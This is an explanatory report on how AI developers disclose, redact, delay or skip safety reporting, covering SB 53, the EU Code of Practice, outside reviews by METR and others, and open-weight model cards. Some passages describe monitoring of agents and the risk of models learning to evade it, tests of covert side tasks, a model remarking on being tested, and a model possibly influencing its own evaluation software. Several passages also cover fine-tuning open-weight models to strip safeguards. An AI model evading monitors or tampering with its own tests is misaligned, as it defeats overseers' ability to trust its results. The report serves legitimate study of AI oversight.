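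Withholding details of safeguards protects the safeguards. The public gets some figures on Anthropic's agent monitoring, such as the roughly 50 agent runs a week that human reviewers examine after software has filtered out false alarms. But without the withheld details, readers can't judge how much skill it would take to avoid the monitoring.

Anthropic was much more open about a weakness it had already fixed. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic published the cause, the scale and the results of its search for misuse, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same mistake. An attacker gains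 little from a description of a flaw that has been fixed, so security is a poor reason to keep an old failure secret indefinitely.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR, which read the full text, concluded in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that publishing any of the five passages would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

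Omissions made for national security are harder to illustrate, because a developer may be unable to explain one without revealing what it protects. The closest example is the US government's testing of Astra before release. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted the model and that the process was "productive". Readers don't know what standard the government applied or whether Astra met it.

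### What California and the EU allow

California's SB 53 and the voluntary EU Code of Practice both let developers withhold material from the public. They differ in who sees the full text and whether the developer must disclose that it removed something.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for cuts in the public version | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | Keeping safety and security measures effective; "sensitive commercial information" |
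| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically | The EU's AI Office |
| Must the developer explain its cuts to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for the cut allows | The code doesn't require it |
| How long the developer keeps the material | Five years for the redacted text | At least ten years for detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards |

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the law, a redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, and the developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction". A bare label would probably not be enough. For example, the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", which hides even its subject. (Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's specific requirements in separate documents, so this isn't evidence of a violation.)

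The reason a company gives for a redaction can matter too. METR found that one of the four passages Anthropic marked as intellectual property did not contain any, although it was commercially sensitive. The EU code would allow a company to remove such a passage from its public summary. SB 53 mentions only trade secrets, so a company that cut the passage from a document required by that law might have to show that it was a trade secret.

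The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive trade-secret redactions could undercut the value of their disclosures. But vague writing is probably a bigger loophole in SB 53 than redaction. The law requires only "summaries" of a developer's risk assessments and their results. A company must give a reason for blacking out a detailed paragraph, but it arguably owes no explanation for writing a vague sentence instead, because it has redacted nothing. This gives companies that want to avoid awkward questions an incentive to be vague.

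The EU's system is better protected against this because a regulator gets the details. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office their Model Reports "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws". They have to publish only a summary, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. No summary is required for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but the code doesn't oblige it to tell anyone if the summary is misleading.

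### Can outside reviewers check the hidden parts?

One solution is to show reviewers the text withheld from the public, which Anthropic tried in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) cut text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It showed all the redacted text to METR, its internal review team and its technical employees more broadly. METR (2025) obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation.

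METR judged the cuts in the pilot report and in the later Opus 4.6 report by the same four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reason the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the hidden text had any bearing on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

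For Opus 4.6, METR thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one of the five passages with little downside, and that the label on the single "public safety" cut should also have mentioned operational security. These complaints are small, and METR's serious objections were to the public argument, including Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey to show that the model's ability to work on its own was limited.

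However, a review of redactions doesn't cover what the company never put in the report. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors. The public knows about the problem only because METR mentioned it in its review. METR says it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information from their private correspondence in the report.

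In a pilot study, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't see the redacted material and so can't judge for themselves whether it affects the conclusions.

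It still relies on METR's judgement and on terms that favoured the companies. They could not veto the final report, but any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing before approving the use of its private information. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

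Reviewers can make their omissions easier to judge by listing them. In a forum comment about METR's public report on an OpenAI model, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed several kinds of material that the report left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He said that none of the omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot verify this, but they know what kinds of material are missing.

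Outside review is also optional in practice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of a Risk Report, but had not done so for the August 2026 report when The Next Web covered it. Anthropic instead gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The review took 24 minutes and concluded that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the incident.

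A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and outsiders can't easily tell what it missed. Still, the objection is specific enough for an outside auditor to check. According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic's updated scaling policy requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public Risk Reports and lets it divide the unredacted review among several outside reviewers. Dividing the work limits how much any one reviewer could leak, but it could also mean no outsider sees the whole argument.

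### Telling the government instead

Developers can give officials information that would be too dangerous to publish. Under California's SB 53, for example, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

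This helps only if the officials can judge what they receive. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a system in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies check their claims. They support the approach but say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The public may learn little about the federal government's testing of AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing them by the start of August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the framework in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or disclose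 who took part.

If testers find a serious flaw and the company fixes it before launch, the public is safer even if the company never reports it. But customers can't treat the testing as evidence of safety if they don't know what it found. When a company says only that the government reviewed its model, the review may have found nothing, found a problem that the company fixed, or found a problem that the company chose not to fix. A company that skipped the review can also choose not to say so.

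Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than withholding some results. A detailed test result might expose a particular weakness, but the general standards that the government asks companies to meet should reveal much less. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to publish those standards. Government testing can also be more open than this, as OpenAI's card for Astra shows by including unfavourable results from the UK's AI Security Institute, with the number of runs.

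### Does vagueness protect the public or the company?

The argument for vague summaries is that details can help attackers. Thousands of honest readers may gain slightly from a full account of a biological test, but one capable attacker could gain a lot, and the developer can't take the information back. A newer concern is that future models may learn how to evade monitoring from published descriptions. Confidentiality can also give outside reviewers more evidence. METR saw internal models and unedited reasoning at four rival companies, which probably would not have shown them to anyone who planned to publish everything.

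These are strong reasons to withhold methods, targets and open weaknesses. They don't explain most of the gaps in published reports, such as xAI's failure to name its outside testers or developers' failure to state what result would have changed their conclusions. Such details probably wouldn't help someone make a weapon, but they would help critics find a badly designed test or an unsupported conclusion. California's legislature was also unpersuaded that companies should decide for themselves what to disclose, since it wrote into SB 53 a finding that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

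METR's criteria work for someone who has the full text. A reader with only the public version can ask four simpler questions:

1. Has the developer said what kind of harm publication would cause, and to whom?
2. Did it remove only the harmful detail and leave the finding, the score and the conditions of the test?
3. Would the same reason apply if the result had made the company look good?
4. Has an independent person who saw the full text said whether it changes the conclusion?

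OpenAI does well on the first two questions for withholding the names of Astra's targets. It gave a plausible reason, and it published how long the attacks took and what tools the model had. Naming an unpatched browser would also be as dangerous in a flattering report. Anthropic does badly on the second question for the incident it fully redacted, if the model's review was right that the company could have published an abstract version.

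The third question needs care when applied to safeguards, because a bad result may itself be dangerous information. A company can safely announce that its filter stopped every attack, but not that a particular attack always works. It can still publish an overall success rate without describing the attacks, but the fourth question matters more in that case.

Suppose a report reads: "We have withheld our biological test results for reasons of public safety." That reason doesn't justify withholding the scores, because a score doesn't tell anyone how to make a weapon. A better version would read: "We have withheld the 200 questions because some describe steps in making a weapon. The model answered 41 per cent correctly and experts averaged 38 per cent. A government institute read the questions and agrees that the model needs stronger safeguards." Publishing the exact score might steer a malicious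 person towards the most capable model, but it adds little to that danger because companies already announce when a model reaches a high level of biological risk. It also lets outsiders check much more of what the company says.

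## How are open-weight and Chinese models documented?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. Many of the best-known open-weight models come from China, but Meta, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral have also released open weights, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. Publishing weights affects what a developer ought to test and when. The developer's home country also affects which regulators see the results, and perhaps how much the public sees.

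### Why a late report matters more for open weights

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, then restored the previous version after outsiders noticed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them using the copies they already have. A company can still fix or withdraw a closed model if its report comes three weeks late, but a late report on an open-weight model can only serve as a warning.

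Users can also switch off any filter that runs alongside an open-weight model, and they can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers who train models to resist this often report that a defence survives thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers have attacked such defences, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. Even if a defence survived thousands of steps, an attacker might get past it in only minutes, for tens of dollars.

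The refusal rate of the released version is therefore a poor guide to what malicious users could do with an open-weight model. Before release, the developer also needs to fine-tune a copy for harmful tasks and run its dangerous-capability evaluations on that copy. It should also test the copy with tools. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model that knew almost nothing about biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

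Supporters of open weights reply that releasing the weights lets more people audit a model and find its flaws, an argument that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges. After DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a nearly frontier model directly, and no company can shut off their access partway through. This partly makes up for a thin report. But outsiders can start only once the weights are public, when attackers have them too. Outsiders also can't easily find out how a developer filtered its training data, and Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

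### What developers published with their models

Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. They looked for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights: removing dangerous training data, training against tampering, testing altered versions, releasing in stages, and tracing copies. Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions. None mentioned the other three safeguards.

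The results don't show a clear divide between Chinese and Western developers. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 each got one to three sentences on training data. The reports on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and one South Korean model, LG's EXAONE-Deep, mentioned none of the five safeguards. Casper and colleagues stress that this is not a scorecard. They recorded what developers reported doing, not how well they did it, and a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. They also left out ordinary refusal tests and separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

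| Model | Release | Safety material at release | Later, or from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Performance benchmarks; none of the five safeguards | Safety tests in a journal version, September 2025 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Weapons and cyber tests described without scores | |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Performance benchmarks; one to three sentences on training data | A separate filter model |
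| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | None of the five safeguards | British and American cyber tests of a successor, GLM-5.2 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Dangerous-capability tests, including on altered versions | |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 45 performance benchmarks in the model card | Outside cyber tests |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | Biology and chemistry scores, and a risk rating | |

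OpenAI did the most testing before an irreversible release. It fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and published a separate paper on the results alongside the weights. It concluded that even these copies fell short of its "High" capability level. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests. The result depends on how capable OpenAI's staff could make the model in the summer of 2025, and someone with a better method or more data might make it more capable.

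Meta had released Llama 4 four months earlier with the report that critics found too short. Its documentation for Muse Glimmer, which is much smaller than the closed Muse Spark, is more informative. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the card on Hugging Face, lists policies on refusals, privacy and irreversible actions by agents, and rates the chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower". Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 that rating only after taking the product's safeguards into account. Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so Glimmer's rating is reassuring only if it would still be accurate without them.

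Muse Glimmer scored 37.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to NVIDIA, which also distributes the model. Human experts average 22 per cent, while Google's open Gemma 4 scored 43.5 per cent and Qwen3.6 scored 33.7. Anyone who wanted a virology assistant could therefore already have used Gemma, an open model of similar size that scored higher. This comparison is useful, but it has the same weakness as xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 was no worse than its rivals. If every developer compares its model with the last open release, models can become dangerous without any single release looking like a big step.

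DeepSeek published safety results for R1 eight months after releasing the model's weights. Its January 2025 paper focused on reasoning and performance. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version whose supplementary material included a safety evaluation, with tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks. These tests covered safeguards more than dangerous capabilities, so they did not show whether an altered R1 could help someone build a weapon.

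DeepSeek and Mistral still publish documents about their models. Free Systems has trading cards for DeepSeek V4-Pro, dated August 2026, and Mistral Medium 3.5, dated May. But in its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai to publish full safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai had promised frameworks in Seoul two years earlier.

### Kimi K3: 45 benchmarks and somebody else's safety tests

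The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. It later published the weights and a technical report together, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The model matched or nearly matched the best closed models on many popular tests. It scored 93.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

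These figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, which reports 45 benchmarks and has no safety section. Moonshot does document the benchmarks carefully. It explains which software it used for each test, reports where it borrowed a rival's score, and notes that it recalibrated some tasks for the graphics chips it had. The footnotes to a coding test that includes some cybersecurity tasks also report how often rival models declined. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks, and Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a fallback. Moonshot gives no figure for Kimi K3, perhaps because the model refused none.

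Other people's documents fill part of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results on July 23, four days before the deadline for the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model is well behind the closed frontier:

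| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | 24 per cent | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model ran its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody gives it initial access. However, the simulation had no human defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. They had to switch off the US models' safeguards to make the comparison.

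The security company Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, found more reason for concern. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular still found the strongest closed models clearly ahead on the hardest operations, but a lag of a few months leaves little time to fix software that a closed model has just learned to attack.

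One of the few public figures on biology comes from the comparison in the Muse Glimmer documentation, where Kimi K3 scored 48.0 per cent on the virology test and beat the other three models on all six biology and chemistry tests. If the model and the virologists took the same version of the virology test, Kimi K3 scored more than twice as high as the average virologist. Moonshot's card does not include this comparison.

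Moonshot's schedule would have allowed a proper report, since the company could still have reconsidered releasing the weights during the 11 days between the launch and its deadline for them. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. A developer could publish its report when it opens the service, let outsiders test the model, and release the weights only after addressing what they find. The two institutes published useful results in a week, though they called them preliminary, ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and reported no results for a fine-tuned version.

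### What studies of Hugging Face found

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They searched the model cards for safety terms based on a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST, and recorded each model's licence and whether it had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 had some specific information on safety, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

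The most common topics were information security, in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in 256. The second figure is surprisingly high, but a keyword search counts disclaimers as well as test results. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or when the safeguards fail. Cards also rarely disclosed which other models had helped train the new one, for example by generating its training data. A company that builds on such a model can't tell where its refusal behavior came from.

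A model's popularity had almost no relationship with how much its card covered. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety terms and Alibaba's Qwen cards used few, while cards for DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss models ranged from sparse to fairly extensive. The study counts models rather than companies, so one developer's habits can shift the averages, and Qwen made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a usage policy from about 21 to about 40 per cent.

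A use policy may have little force. About 61 per cent of the models had a permissive licence, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use the model for nearly anything. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate list of forbidden uses. They propose licences that include the use restrictions, along with a standard safety card that would cover what a model was built from, how the developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in tests. These changes would make open-weight documentation more consistent, though a licence won't deter someone already planning a crime.

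*Responsible AI in the OSS*, an earlier and much larger study by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, uses data collected in June 2024 on 456,545 ready-to-use projects, about 65 per cent of those on Hugging Face. Developers had documented an evaluation in 15.9 per cent of them and risks in 2.2 per cent, or roughly 10,000 projects. The 2.2 per cent is hard to compare with the 75 per cent of popular models that have safety information, because the study is older and most projects on Hugging Face are small, many of them by amateurs. Some, such as a student's model for sorting film reviews, don't need a section on bioweapons. The figure is evidence about the habits of open-source developers in general, not about frontier models.

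Its smaller samples are more relevant. Among 7,902 projects with enough information and a true open-source licence, developers who reported evaluations were much more likely to document risks. But among 789 models entered in Hugging Face's best-known leaderboard for language models, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for high scores may distract developers from risks. The data can't show that competition caused this, though that explanation fits a card like Kimi K3's.

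### How well do the explanations hold up?

Cost is a good explanation for gaps in small projects' safety documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that thorough evaluation takes expertise that volunteers may not have, and that developers may fear losing users if they list a model's dangers. An internal Hugging Face study found that people considered the risks section the longest and hardest part of a model card to complete. Cost is a weak explanation for Alibaba, and not much better for Moonshot, which could afford to run or collect results on 45 benchmarks. Full tests of altered versions of a model are expensive, but a few existing safety benchmarks would have added little to that work.

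Chinese developers may also have safety results that they give only to the government. China requires companies to submit security assessments before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Regulators don't publish the full filings, so the filings don't help users outside China who download a model's weights. The Future of Life Institute attributes much of the credit it gives Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Some unpublished testing therefore probably exists. It is much less clear whether this testing includes dangerous-capability evaluations, because China's rules for these services have focused on matters such as prohibited content, discrimination and privacy.

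For Kimi K3, outside evaluations are more useful than anything on safety in the developer's own card. But such evaluations explain the gap in developers' own reporting only if developers report less because they expect others to test their models, and there is no good evidence of that. Governments also choose which models and risks to test, so Moonshot could not have counted on two institutes publishing a biology assessment before it released the weights, and neither did.

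Some developers may disagree about which risks matter. The best evidence concerns a Western company, Mistral, whose leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier models and sometimes dismisses them, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The institute also warned Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai that relying entirely on government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about the dangers of much more advanced AI. The panel includes critics of the industry, but the differences between Meta's cards and Alibaba's, and between gpt-oss and nearly every other open-weight release, also suggest that documentation depends heavily on what each company chooses to test and publish. Although Alibaba has no published framework, the institute credited it with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

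## Why are safety reports late, thin or skipped?

Developers have given few reasons for late or missing safety reports. The reasons they have given, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, explain why a company thought it didn't have to publish a report yet, but not why it chose not to publish one anyway. Critics and researchers have therefore inferred other reasons, such as haste, fear of lawsuits and fines too small to deter companies.

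### Did companies cut testing short to launch sooner?

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, and sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). That explanation comes from insiders, not from the company. One tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

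Michael Chen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), collected the testing periods that developers and outside testers have disclosed. He used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the original sources. The main entries are:

| Model | Outside tester | Time before launch | Chen's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before; length of access not stated | OpenAI |
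| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Google |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | OpenAI |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | METR |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI; METR |
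| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less | Anthropic; a research paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |

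The list doesn't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, after the period the Financial Times described. GPT-4 is also a poor baseline, because nobody has disclosed how long any one expert could use it. For some testers, a week was an improvement. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023.

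The clearest fall is at Anthropic. The British institute had eight days to test one model, but only three working days to test another released 73 days later. Its American counterpart had a week with each. Chen could include only models with disclosed times, so the true pattern may be better or worse. More recent reporting suggests that it got worse, as some testers said in July that they were getting days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

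Almost all these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 came closest, since METR received its first version four weeks before launch. With three weeks or less, outside testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs for a complicated task, or repeat a failed test, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model so much before release that the early results no longer apply.

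Apollo Research ran into this limit with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on January 24 and another on January 26, less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks about being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published Apollo's statement that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. Lack of time was only part of the problem, since even a month with the same tests would not have helped much.

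In the same card, Anthropic came closer than most developers to admitting that haste affects its evidence. Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was evaluating it, partly because of time pressure. Anthropic didn't think this created a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its test results.

Outside testers lack the leverage to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that they have to stay on a company's "good side". According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic and Google promise outside evaluation only "as appropriate" and OpenAI only "when available and feasible". Testers who get access often share one connection with others and quickly reach its usage limit. Harder tests also cost more. The testing company EquiStamp considered building a cybersecurity benchmark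 from unpublished flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### Do faster releases mean later reports?

There is no good public count of each company's releases to compare with its reporting. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, or about 47 a year across all four. That average includes years when the companies released very little, and GovAI's summary doesn't break the total down by company.

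xAI's record in 2026 counts against a simple link between speed and lateness. It released Grok 4.3 72 days after the Grok 4.20 beta, Grok 4.5 69 days after that, and Grok 4.6 after another 35 days. Over the same period its documentation gap shrank from seven weeks to nothing, so the company was releasing models faster and reporting on them sooner.

Haste therefore explains thin outside testing better than it explains late reports.

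Writing a safety report takes work, but some companies finish by launch day. Anthropic published about 153 pages with Claude Opus 4.5 and 212 with Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. It saved some effort by reusing its descriptions of many tests. The Opus 4.5 changelog lists a replaced chart and a new section on launch day, so staff were probably still finishing the report when the model was released. Anthropic published the separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6 five days late, though it had said at launch that the report would follow. A company with fewer staff might need longer, but xAI took 49 days to publish eight pages on Grok 4.20. The delay seems to be due more to the report being a low priority than to a shortage of writers.

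### Rivals, bad publicity and lawsuits

OpenAI gave competition as one reason for leaving technical details, including architecture and training methods, out of its GPT-4 report. Sidhpurwala and colleagues doubt that keeping a model's basic design secret protects much, because that design is already widely known. Competition is a better reason for keeping safeguards secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that details of safeguards could be valuable to a competitor, because a company with strong safeguards can release a model that it might otherwise have to hold back.

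Rivals can also use published findings without paying for the tests. xAI judged Grok 4.20 partly by comparing it with other frontier models, which is cheaper when their developers have already published test results. But this advantage is small, because rivals can't copy a model from its score on a virology test.

Companies' choices about what to publish suggest that they worry more about looking bad than about helping competitors. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and point out that good capability results help sell a model. Only three of the 13 companies they studied, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. A rival would learn at least as much from a coding score as from a jailbreak score, so secrecy from competitors doesn't explain the difference well. Fear of embarrassment explains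 it better, although no company has given that as a reason. Risk tests are also harder to run and sometimes dangerous to describe, which may also be part of the reason.

According to *Ensuring mutual privacy*, a developer has a commercial reason to be vague about which version of its model outsiders tested, because a cautious version may do better in an audit while a more permissive one is easier to sell. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which a company discloses facts or meets targets that make it look safe but do little to make anyone safer.

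Fear of liability is the least documented of these motives. If a developer writes down that its model could help with a biological attack, and an attack follows, the report may become evidence that the company knew. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested developers might have "strong reasons to suppress" such information unless those who share it have legal protection. This is informed opinion about incentives rather than evidence of what any company did. OpenAI still published its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic still disclosed that its bioweapons filters were off on contractor platforms for nearly a year, though lawyers may well have softened the wording of both.

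### A $1 million fine and a week of revenue

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In August 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $40 billion. At $40 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

This comparison exaggerates what a company gains by launching a week early, because customers would keep paying for its older models in the meantime. If the new model raises revenue by 2 per cent, a week's delay costs about $15 million, still 15 times the maximum fine for one violation. The fine would exceed the lost revenue only if the model raised revenue by less than 0.13 per cent.

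SB 53's fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that would have to postpone a launch to finish its report, but lawsuits and lost customers might. Someone harmed by a model could use a missing report to argue that its developer had been careless, and SB 53's cap on fines doesn't limit what a court could award them. Losing one large business contract could also cost the developer more than $1 million a year. However, these costs may never arrive, while the revenue from an early launch starts immediately.

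Companies change their release plans when they take a legal risk seriously. GovAI found 68 cases in which one of the four companies it studied released a model later in the EU or UK than in the United States, or not at all. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Barriers to release seemed higher in the EU than in the UK, although the two have similar data protection rules, probably because EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and were slower to clarify them. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models weren't yet enforceable in the period covered. This suggests that companies respond to the chance of enforcement as well as to the wording of a law.

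### The disclosure trap

A company that reports more test results can get worse coverage, which gives it a reason to report less next time. Suppose two companies release equally safe models. One publishes 40 test results, six of them bad, and the other publishes ten, one of them bad. A critic who reads both reports will find more problems at the first company.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown all the company's current cybersecurity tests and that it was getting harder to rule out dangerous abilities with confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz used those admissions in the first part of his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, to argue that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing. In the second part he wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down", although he thought it had been right to release the model. He would have had much less to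 criticise if Anthropic had written only that Opus 4.6 was below its thresholds.

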